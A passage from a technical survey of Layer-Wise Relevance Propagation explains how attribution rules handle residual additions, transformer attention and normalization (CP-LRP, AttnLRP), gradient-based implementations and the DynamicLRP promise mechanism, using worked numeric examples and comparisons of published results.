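Canonization also changes which rule settings work best. In the search for γ values on VGG-13, the value for the first convolutions that scored best on the faithfulness measure depended strongly on whether the network was canonized. An implementer should therefore canonize before tuning the rules, because settings chosen for the original network may not suit the merged one.

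### Residual additions as hidden components

The same choice of decomposition arises in residual networks such as ResNet, where each block adds the output of a skip connection to that of its convolutions. The default derivative would double the relevance at this addition, so the addition needs its own backward mapping.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida et al., 2024) compares two ways of dividing the relevance between two branches. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting divides it in proportion to the absolute values of their outputs, whereas LRP-0 would use the signed values.

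Suppose the skip connection carries 3, the convolutions produce −1, and the sum of 2 has a relevance of 2. The skip connection and the convolutions then receive these shares:

| Rule at the addition | Skip connection | Convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio-based | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but the ratio-based rule gives the convolutions a positive share even though they lower the sum. Bach and colleagues' linear classifier showed the same fault.

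The result can also depend on whether the addition is a separate component. Suppose the last convolution adds contributions of 5 and −4, the skip connection carries 1, and the block's output is again 2. With a separate addition, z+ gives 1 to each branch, and the convolution passes all of its share to the input that contributed 5. If a program treats the convolution and the addition as one linear layer, z+ splits the 2 in proportion to 5 and 1, giving 1.67 and 0.33. LRP-0 gives 5, −4 and 1 in both cases.

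Otsuki and colleagues tested their rules on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. They measured the class probability as the top-ranked pixels were added to an empty image, and again as the same pixels were removed from the original. Their score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. Some versions of their method sent no relevance through skip connections that copy their input unchanged.

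| Splitting rule | No relevance through unchanged copies | Relevance through all skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Ratio-based | 0.510 | 0.545 |

The best version scored 0.545. Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolution's activations by their gradients, scored 0.371, and an existing version of LRP scored 0.011. But Otsuki and colleagues also rounded each map to eight levels. In a separate test, rounding alone raised the score from 0.376, hardly better than Grad-CAM's, to 0.510, a much larger difference than any between the splitting rules. Rounding gives many pixels the same value, so the order in which the test adds or removes them depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

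Otsuki and colleagues also checked conservation on 100 images. The total relevance at the network's input and at the inputs of the first and last blocks matched the predicted probability. Their method passes relevance through batch normalization unchanged, which conserves the total automatically, even when a negative scale reverses the effect of every input, as in the example that gave (2, 0) instead of (0, 2). The check therefore confirms that no relevance disappears at the additions, but it cannot detect an error in how the method treats batch normalization.

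The more recent *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) changes the rule itself to avoid the small denominators of LRP-0. The new rule multiplies a neuron's relevance by each input's signed contribution and divides by the number of inputs instead of the neuron's sum. It has no parameters to tune, but conserves relevance only up to a factor. The method still needs a division at skip connections, because the two branches pass through different numbers of layers. Their scores are therefore on different scales, and the program must normalize them before adding them.

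This rule depends on the decomposition even in a linear network. For y = 2x₁ at the input (2, 1), the attributions are (8, 0) if the program merges the layers and (8, 2) if it keeps them separate. LRP-0 gives the same attributions either way because it divides by the neuron's sum, the step that Nyiri and Gibaru removed.

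## Transformers: rules for attention and layer normalization

Batch normalization in a trained network uses a stored mean and variance, so it can be merged into a neighboring layer. Transformers cannot be simplified this way because they compute normalization factors and attention weights for each input, from the same features that the attribution has to score. LRP's rules for linear layers do not cover these operations. The two main extensions, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, handle normalization the same way but attention differently.

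### What attention computes

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. An attention head moves information between tokens. Linear layers turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. To compute the output o for token j, the head compares the query of j with the key of every token i, converts the results into weights, and adds up the values with those weights:

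zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

Aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zⱼₘ)

oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the scores z are the logits. The second line is the softmax function, which produces positive weights that sum to 1.

Transformers also contain layer normalization (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

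The older LRP rules cover the linear layers, activation functions and skip connections of a transformer, but not these three operations:

- **Products of two activations.** A linear layer multiplies each activation by a fixed weight. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all of these depend on the input.
- **Softmax.** Each attention weight depends on all the logits, and the function returns positive weights even if every logit is zero.
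- **Normalization.** Each entry is divided by a number that depends on all entries.

A very small attention head, with two tokens and single numbers instead of vectors, can show the effect of different rules. The query is 1, the keys are 1.10 and 0, and the values are 6 and 2. The logits are then 1.10 and 0, softmax turns them into the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 · 6 + 0.25 · 2 = 5.

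### Why Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance

In a ReLU network without biases, Gradient × Input attributions sum to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves that attention and LayerNorm both break this property.

When Gradient × Input is applied to LayerNorm, the inputs receive only a fraction δ / (Var + δ) of the relevance at the outputs, where Var is the variance of the entries and δ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical δ of 10⁻⁶, about one millionth remains. Gradient × Input measures the effect of scaling the input, which has almost no effect on LayerNorm's output because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. For example, ignoring δ, LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1).

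In attention, the relevance assigned by Gradient × Input usually sums to more or less than the output. The method distributes the whole output among the values, then assigns additional relevance to the queries and keys for their effect on the attention weights. Ali and colleagues show that, for centered inputs, the difference is twice a covariance between the logits and the tokens' vectors. In the example head, the covariance between logits and values is 0.82, so the attribution sums to 5 + 2 · 0.82 ≈ 6.65 instead of 5.

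Ali and colleagues also compared the total attribution with the output of two trained transformers. For the one that classified handwritten digits, the Gradient × Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the output, so inputs with high class scores tended to receive low totals.

### CP-LRP: treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear layers, and LRP-0 applies to them. At the attention head, the value of token i receives the fraction

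Aⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₘ Aⱼₘvₘ

of the relevance at output j, computed separately for each entry of the vector. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In the example head, it gives 4.5 to the first value, 0.5 to the second, and nothing to the query or the keys. For the normalized vector (1, −1) above, it divides the first entry's relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5.

To implement the method, a programmer detaches the attention weights and the standard deviation from the gradient calculation and then computes Gradient × Input as usual, with no new backward code. The resulting attribution totals closely followed the output in both trained transformers. Ali and colleagues say biases cause the small remaining differences.

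They also tested each change separately. Starting from an empty input, they added the tokens or graph nodes with the highest scores first and recorded the probability of the correct class as they went. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for four of their nine datasets, and higher values are better.

| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Constant attention weights | Constant normalization factor | Both |
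|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

The normalization rule accounts for most of the improvement. On all nine datasets, the normalization rule alone did better than the attention rule alone, which slightly lowered the score on IMDB and BACE. These results support treating the normalization factor as constant much more strongly than they support treating the attention weights as constant.

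### AttnLRP: equal shares and an expanded softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the normalization rule and derives it from a Taylor expansion around zero. It sends relevance through both factors of each product and through the softmax, because treating attention weights as constant would give no relevance to the queries and keys, which determine which tokens the head uses.

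For a product of N activations, each factor receives an equal share:

R(factor) = R(product) / N

Achtibat and colleagues split a product's relevance equally among its factors, a rule they derive in more than one way, including from Shapley values. The factors are equally necessary because the product is zero if any of them is zero. At the attention head, the method first divides the output's relevance among the terms Aⱼᵢvᵢ in proportion to their size, then splits each term's share equally between the weight Aⱼᵢ and the value vᵢ.

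For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order expansion at the actual logits:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₘ R(Aₘ))

In the example head, the terms 4.5 and 0.5 are each split equally between a weight and a value, so the two weights receive relevances of 2.25 and 0.25, as do the two values. The first logit receives 1.10 · (2.25 − 0.75 · 2.5) = 0.41, which is split equally between the query and the first key. The second logit is zero, so it receives nothing.

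| Part of the head | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| Second value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| First key | 0.82 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0.82 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 6.65 | 5.00 | 2.91 |

AttnLRP's attribution sums to 2.91 because the softmax receives relevance of 2.5 and passes on only 0.41. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden bias in the softmax. Even when all logits are zero, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, and no input causes this constant part.

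Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either by passing each weight's relevance to its logit unchanged or by distributing the bias's share equally. Both can assign relevance to a logit of zero. If that logit is the sum of the products 2 and −2, the next step divides each product by a number close to zero. On a question about Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues got scores between −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵ with these methods, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

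They then compared AttnLRP with other methods on language models and on a vision transformer (ViT), which treats image patches as tokens. The first three rows below give the area between the two perturbation curves, where higher is better. The last two rows give the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

| Model and task | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
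|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 0.80 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The largest gain was on Mixtral, whose feed-forward layers also multiply activations together and use a softmax to distribute tokens among several subnetworks. On the vision transformer, the attention rule made little difference. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with the gamma rule, which AttnLRP also uses on this model.

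AttnLRP also assigns a relevance to every hidden neuron. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", a neuron that responds to texts about cold was among the most relevant. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which they had found with a prompt about sugar. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the second neuron can steer the output, but because the experiment changed both neurons at once, it does not show how much the first contributed to "Arctic".

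### The rules as changes to the gradient

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP can be computed as Gradient × Input on a rewritten network. The rewriting changes the network's gradient but not its output, as in the version of LRP that Samek and colleagues used for ResNet-50. In the table, square brackets mark the terms treated as constants.

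| Operation | Rule | Rewritten forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function g | Relevance unchanged | z · [g(z)/z] |
| LayerNorm | Constant factor | (x − mean) / [standard deviation] |
| Attention weight times value, CP-LRP | All relevance to the value | [A] · v |
| Product of activations, AttnLRP | Half to each factor | ½ab + [½ab] |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | First-order expansion | No change |

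If s is the gradient at the product, the gradient at a is ½b · s. Multiplying this by a gives ½ab · s, which is half the product's relevance, so the split is equal. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is the same as Gradient × Input. Linear layers need no change either, and the program no longer divides by their sums, so it does not need an ε there.

In code, AttnLRP changes two lines of an attention head:

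```python
def halve(p):
    return 0.5 * p + (0.5 * p).detach()

def attention(q, k, v):
    logits = halve(q @ k.T) / sqrt(d)
    weights = softmax(logits)
    return halve(weights @ v)
```

For CP-LRP, the last line would return `weights.detach() @ v`, and the logits would stay the same. AttnLRP halves the ordinary gradient once on the path to the values and twice on the path to the queries and keys, so the factors are 1/2 and 1/4, as the table for the example head shows. A program can apply these factors outside the attention function, which helps when a framework computes all of attention in a single call.

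LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, offers a gradient-based implementation and an older one that computes each rule explicitly. Arras and colleagues found that their own gradient-based code ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the explicit implementation on the language model BERT, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

LXT's "How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?" derives the same method for a feed-forward block with the SiLU activation function. Its sample code for SiLU's modified gradient returns an undefined variable, so it stops with an error unless the user corrects it.

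To use the library, a programmer patches the code of a model family, runs the model forward and backward, and multiplies the token vectors by their gradient. Starting the backward pass from 1 is correct here, unlike in Zennit, because multiplying by the activations later supplies the scale of the output score.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists patches for Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. It also states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. Each new architecture needs a new patch. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to remove this requirement by assigning rules to individual tensor operations.

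Most of GPT-2's output logits are negative, and LXT's *Quickstart* warns that this may reverse the signs of the heatmap, especially for short prompts. It suggests starting with 1 at the predicted token and −1/N at all others, where N is the size of the vocabulary. The attribution then explains roughly how far the predicted token's logit is above the average. This difference is better defined than the logit itself, because adding the same number to every logit can change their signs without changing the predicted probabilities.

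### Which rule finds the subject of a verb?

In a study that shares two authors with the AttnLRP paper, Arras and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known linguistic answer. A language model chose between singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each of the more than 28,000 sentences had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so the right choice should depend on the subject. The attribution explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

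The comparison included ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights and normalization factors constant but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Size of the gradient | Gradient × Input |
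|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.555 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but both methods that treat attention weights as constant beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed. Negative logits are an unlikely cause, because the attribution explained a difference that is positive whenever the prediction is correct. LXT now offers CP-LRP as an alternative for GPT-2. For a new model family, it is therefore safer to test both AttnLRP and CP-LRP than to assume that the newer one is better.

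### Grouping a product in two ways

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the attributions for a product of three factors depend on how the program groups them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that the method is not implementation invariant. Let y = abc, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so y = 24. If the program computes ab first, the backward pass assigns 12 to c and 12 to ab, then splits the latter into 6 for a and 6 for b. If the program computes bc first, a receives 12.

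| Calculation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ab)c | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| a(bc) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| abc as one component | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the first row and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the second. The third row applies AttnLRP's rule for N factors to the whole product, and the result is also the Shapley solution. Splitting the product into two steps therefore departs from the principle that justified the equal split. Leave-one-out, which occludes one input at a time, gives every factor a score of 24 under any grouping, but these scores do not sum to the output.

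Linear attention, which some efficient transformers use, contains such a product because it multiplies queries, keys and values directly, without softmax. The values receive half of the relevance if the program multiplies queries by keys first, and the queries receive half if it multiplies keys by values first.

You et al. tested this on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They used two networks with the same weights and 85 percent accuracy that differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave the same attributions for both. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero for both networks, at 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so an attribution can be independent of the implementation and still disagree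 with leave-one-out.

Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is sensitive to grouping but does not measure the error in ordinary language models. You et al. suggest treating a larger part of attention as one component, similar to merging batch normalization with a convolution, but did not test the idea.

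### Does bypassing the softmax bring LRP closer to leave-one-out?

You et al. also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, using two sets of film reviews. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted logit. They also ran a perturbation test, removing tokens in order of relevance. Higher removal scores in the table are better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
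|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB, where the reviews are longer, the difference almost disappeared. You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's 12 layers. Agreement improved most when they replaced it in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

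They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error and give two reasons. If all logits are close to zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, and LRP spreads relevance over tokens that have no real effect. If the logits are large but similar, removing one token can change the output greatly even though the gradient at the actual logits is small. But CP-LRP drops both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of the two causes the disagreement.

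Treating leave-one-out as the correct answer is also questionable. In the removal test, it scored below both LRP variants on both datasets, with less than half their score on IMDB. One likely reason is that reviews often repeat their verdict. Removing one of two equally clear words barely changes the model's output, so leave-one-out gives both words low attribution scores.

In the example head, CP-LRP and AttnLRP both give the second token a positive score, even though its presence lowers the output. Masking the first token leaves only the second, so the output falls from 5 to 2. Masking the second raises the output to 6, because the first token then receives all the weight. Leave-one-out therefore gives (3, −1), whereas the second token scores 0.5 under CP-LRP and 0.25 under AttnLRP. The gradient at the second logit is correctly negative, since more weight on this token would lower the output.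 CP-LRP never uses this gradient, and AttnLRP multiplies it by the logit, which is zero in this example.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores token order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings.

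The loss is easiest to see when the model adds position vectors at the input. If one entry of a token's vector is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the epsilon rule gives 6 to the token and 2 to the position. A program that multiplies the gradient only by the token's vector, as LXT's example for BERT does, reports the 6 and drops the 2. A conservation check on such a model has to include the position's share, or it will report an error even when the rules are correct.

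For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an additional factor, which receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key in every layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its vector and of its position in all layers. Because this sum leaves out negative relevance, the final scores do not add up to the output, even though the individual rules conserve relevance.

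They compared this method with AttnLRP by adding tokens in order of relevance and measuring the class probability and the squared error relative to the original output. Higher probability and lower error are better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP, probability | With positions, probability | AttnLRP, error | With positions, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.796 | 7.63 | 6.52 |
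| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.806 | 8.07 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.377 | 66.40 | 61.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.562 | 41.70 | 40.47 |

On TinyLlama, the error fell by 39 percent. The text of *Revisiting LRP* gives 51 percent, but that figure matches the result for the version that uses only positional relevance and ignores the token vectors. This version often performed almost as well as AttnLRP, so positional relevance clearly contains information about which tokens matter.

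Results on vision transformers were mixed. In tests that removed the least relevant image patches first, the new method kept predictions more stable at all three model sizes, by about 4 points on average. In tests that removed the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

The result also depends on how the layers are summed. Without separate positive sums for each layer, the probability on Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, so the improvement comes from combining positional relevance with this method of summing. The published comparison does not include a version of AttnLRP that also leaves out negative scores, which would help separate the two effects.

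### Relevance patching and other uses inside the model

The same backward pass can identify which parts of a model produce a behavior. Researchers often test this with activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different input and measures the change in the output. This is exact but needs a separate forward pass for every component. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Arras and colleagues suggested that LRP might work better here than the gradient because it had found the relevant tokens more accurately.

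Relevance patching (RelP), introduced in 2025, applies this idea to circuit discovery, the search for the small set of components that carries out a task. It replaces the gradient in the approximation with the coefficients of LRP's backward pass. These coefficients come from the same rules, so decisions about constant attention weights or equal splits also affect which components appear in the circuit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which presents another method for attributing predictions to components, cites RelP as earlier work.

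*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series, to estimate which variables influence which others. It averages each variable's absolute relevance over many inputs and uses this average in place of the average squared derivative. The two measures can rank variables differently, as Gradient × Input and the plain gradient can, but rescaling all variables to a similar range before training reduces this problem.

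## DynamicLRP: taking single tensor operations as the components

DynamicLRP is a version of LRP whose components are single tensor operations, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of layers. Lee and Millan Arias introduced it in December 2025 in *Always Keep Your Promises*. PyTorch records a graph of these operations during the forward pass so it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP reads this graph, so users do not have to patch the model's code or attach hooks to its modules.

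### A short list of operations instead of a growing list of layers

In 2019, Alber advised treating each layer as one component. A new family of networks would then typically need new mappings only for its new layers. He also listed attention as a layer type that most propagation methods could not yet handle.

Lee and Millan Arias start from the work of writing those mappings, which continues because new architectures keep introducing new layers. But programmers build these layers from a limited set of operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, including arithmetic, matrix multiplication, pooling, activation functions, and many that only rearrange values. Convolution, batch normalization, LayerNorm, and a complete attention calculation each count as one operation, despite involving several steps, because PyTorch can record each as a single node.

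To apply LXT's explicit rules to skip connections, a programmer has to find each line that adds two tensors and replace the plus sign with a call to the library's addition function. DynamicLRP needs no such change because the plus sign already creates an addition node in the graph. It also doesn't change PyTorch's gradient calculation, so a program can compute gradients and relevance side by side.

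However, an operation's type does not always determine which rule it needs. For example, an attention head contains two matrix products, but CP-LRP treats the attention weights in the second one as constants. autoLRP, a 2026 PyTorch library by Waleed Alasad that also works on single operations, handles this with analyzers. These examine the graph before the backward pass and label nodes with information about their role, such as which factor of a product holds the softmax weights. The matching condition can then use the label instead of the operation's name.

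Normalization raises the same problem. Many Llama implementations compute RMSNorm in separate steps. They square the entries, take the mean, compute one over the square root, and multiply the original entries by this normalization factor. Suppose the entries are 3 and 1, and each normalized entry has a relevance of 1. Treating the factor as a constant gives the original entries relevances of (1, 1). If a program instead applied AttnLRP's equal split to the multiplication, half of the relevance would go to the factor. The mean would divide that half in the ratio of the squares, 9 to 1, and the result would be (1.4, 0.6), which also sums to 2.

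### The missing inputs of an addition

Automatic differentiation stores only the values it needs to compute derivatives. The derivative of a product ab with respect to a is b, so a multiplication node stores its factors if both require gradients. The derivative of a sum with respect to any of its terms is always 1, so an addition node does not store the terms.

LRP needs those terms to divide relevance among the inputs. If an addition receives −1 and 6 and has a relevance of 5, LRP-0 divides the 5 in proportion to −1 and 6, but the node has neither number. Lee and Millan Arias list six operations with this problem: addition, sum, mean, concatenation, stacking, and unbinding, which splits a tensor into slices.

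When the inputs a rule needs are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the rule. It records the relevance it still has to divide in a *promise*, then searches further along the graph for stored values from which it can recompute those inputs.

The output of the example network, y = −h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, can serve as a small graph. Suppose the program handles each hidden unit separately, first adds 2h₂ and h₃, and then adds −h₁. For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 3, 0). The two additions, the sign change and the multiplication by the fixed number 2 do not store the activations they receive. Each ReLU stores its output, because its derivative depends on whether that output is positive. With LRP-0 at both additions, the backward pass runs as follows:

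1. A relevance of 5 arrives at the outer addition. The program creates a promise with one branch for each of the two missing inputs.
2. The first branch reaches the sign change, which has no stored activation. The program notes the operation's forward function and its backward rule, and moves on.
3. At the first ReLU, the branch finds the stored value 1. The program applies the sign change to it and gets −1, the first missing input.
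4. The second branch reaches the inner addition, which also lacks its inputs. The program creates a second promise beneath the first, with two branches of its own.
5. These branches find 3 at the second ReLU and 0 at the third. Multiplying the 3 by 2 gives 6, so the inner addition has the inputs 6 and 0. Their sum, 6, is the second missing input of the outer addition.
6. The program can now divide the relevance. The outer addition splits 5 into −1 and 6, and the inner addition splits this 6 into 6 and 0. The backward rules noted along the way carry the shares to the ReLUs, which receive (−1, 6, 0).

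These are the same hidden relevances that LRP-0 gave when the output layer was one component. Before step 6, the program finds values at the ReLUs but sends no relevance through them.

The search always ends because every path through the graph leads to a parameter or to the network's input, and both have known values. For this to hold, the user must switch on gradient tracking for the input. The stored values must also still exist, so a program that runs PyTorch's ordinary backward pass beforehand must set it to keep them.

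autoLRP avoids the search altogether. It wraps the input before the forward pass and replaces a handful of operations with versions that save whatever their rules will need. This is simpler, but the program has to hold the additional values in memory from the forward pass onward. DynamicLRP saves nothing extra at that stage and recomputes the values later.

### A deadlock at residual connections

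In a residual block, the convolutions and the skip connection start from the same input x. Suppose again that the skip connection carries 3, the convolutions produce −1, and their sum, 2, has a relevance of 2. For the promise at the addition, the program needs the 3, which it can find at the operation that produced x.

But a backward pass normally visits an operation only after everything that used its output has sent relevance back, so it must visit the operation that produced x after the convolutions. The convolutions cannot start until the addition has divided its relevance, and the addition needs x to do that. Because each step depends on another, the program would never finish.

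DynamicLRP resolves this circular dependency with a *pre-promise*, which lets the search read a stored value before its normal turn without passing relevance through that point. The addition gets the 3 it needs and, under LRP-0, sends relevance of 3 along the skip connection and −1 to the convolutions. Once the convolutions have passed on their share, the program adds the relevance from both paths and continues from x. If the convolutions conserve relevance, the total at x is again 2.

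As in ordinary backpropagation, merging the two paths before continuing also prevents the program from processing the same operation twice.

### Bounds on time and memory

Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time grows in proportion to the number of operations plus the number of connections between them, as it does for an ordinary backward pass. This holds because no two branches search through the same intermediate operation, so the program recomputes each one at most once. The additional memory is at most proportional to the number of promises times the size of the largest stored activation.

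The bounds describe how resource use grows, but the constant factor depends on the network. RoBERTa-large, a language model, needs 243 promises for 1,465 operations, and the vision transformer ViT-B-16 needs 224 for 779. Flan-T5-large needs 798 promises for 5,713 operations, while a version fine-tuned with small adapter layers needs only 847 for 10,897. Lee and Millan Arias interpret the lower share of promises as a sign that more complicated models add little overhead. However, between the two Flan-T5-large versions, the total distance the program searches to keep its promises rises from 980 to 2,972 steps.

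After the first run, DynamicLRP stores the search paths and reuses them for later inputs. This works as long as the recorded graph stays the same, but the graph may change in a model such as Mixtral, where the input determines which subnetworks run.

### Coverage and attribution quality

Lee and Millan Arias counted how many recorded operations, or nodes, had a rule in 15 networks, including the speech recognizer Whisper, the chart reader DePlot, and Mamba, a language model without attention. The abstract of an available version reports that 99.92 percent of 31,465 nodes had a rule, or about 31,440, but the detailed results report 31,464. The counts for the individual networks add up to only 30,865, though they also show just one node without a rule.

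That node computes a layer's weights from other parameters in the speech model Wav2Vec2. It is not on a path from the audio input to the output, so the gap should not affect the attribution of the input. The coverage figures are strong evidence that the program runs on very different networks without special code. They do not measure whether each rule suits its operation's role, and nodes that only reshape a tensor count as much as those that multiply activations.

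To measure attribution quality, Lee and Millan Arias computed the area between the two perturbation curves, removing parts of each image by blurring them. They tested VGG16 on 3,800 images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the vision transformer on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| Network | Method | Perturbation score | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
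| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |

DynamicLRP was about a quarter slower than Zennit on VGG16 and about 60 percent faster than AttnLRP on the transformer. It used roughly two thirds more memory in both cases.

DynamicLRP's small advantage on VGG16 comes from better identifying the pixels that the network needs least. When the test removed the least relevant pixels first, the loss was 0.88 for DynamicLRP and 1.02 for Zennit, where lower is better. When it removed the most relevant pixels first, Zennit did slightly better, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.65 for DynamicLRP. A random ranking gave a loss of 2.40 in both cases.

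On the language model Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP clearly outperformed DynamicLRP, scoring 3.73 to 3.18 on film reviews and 3.16 to 2.59 on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. Lee and Millan Arias suggest that DynamicLRP spreads relevance more evenly over equally influential tokens and that tests based on rankings favor sharper peaks. This explanation is incomplete because sharper peaks change the score only if they change the order of the tokens, so the two methods must have ranked some tokens differently. A different treatment of RMSNorm could have this effect, but the comparison does not isolate individual rules.

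The results were better on questions whose answer is a passage in a given text. The researchers discarded the relevance of the question's words and checked whether the highest-scoring remaining token was part of the model's chosen answer. On BERT, it was in 98.6 percent of cases for DynamicLRP and 80.5 percent for AttnLRP. DynamicLRP reached 97.5 percent on RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent on Flan-T5-large. The researchers give no AttnLRP results for these two models and mark them as unsupported, although Achtibat and colleagues had tested AttnLRP on the larger Flan-T5-XL.

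Agreement with the correct answer is a less useful measure because it also depends on how often the model is right. On BERT, DynamicLRP's top token was nearly always in the answer BERT gave, but it was in the correct answer only 57.9 percent of the time.

### Three treatments of a bias

Finer components also create a new choice at linear layers with a bias. Such a layer can be split into a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, and the method then has to divide the addition's relevance between the weighted sum and the bias.

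The function −4x₁ + 2x₂ + 8, which came from merging a batch normalization with the layer before it, shows how much this matters. At the input (2, 1), x₁ contributes −8 and x₂ contributes 2, for a total of −6. The bias adds 8, so the output and its relevance are both 2.

| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Both inputs | Bias |
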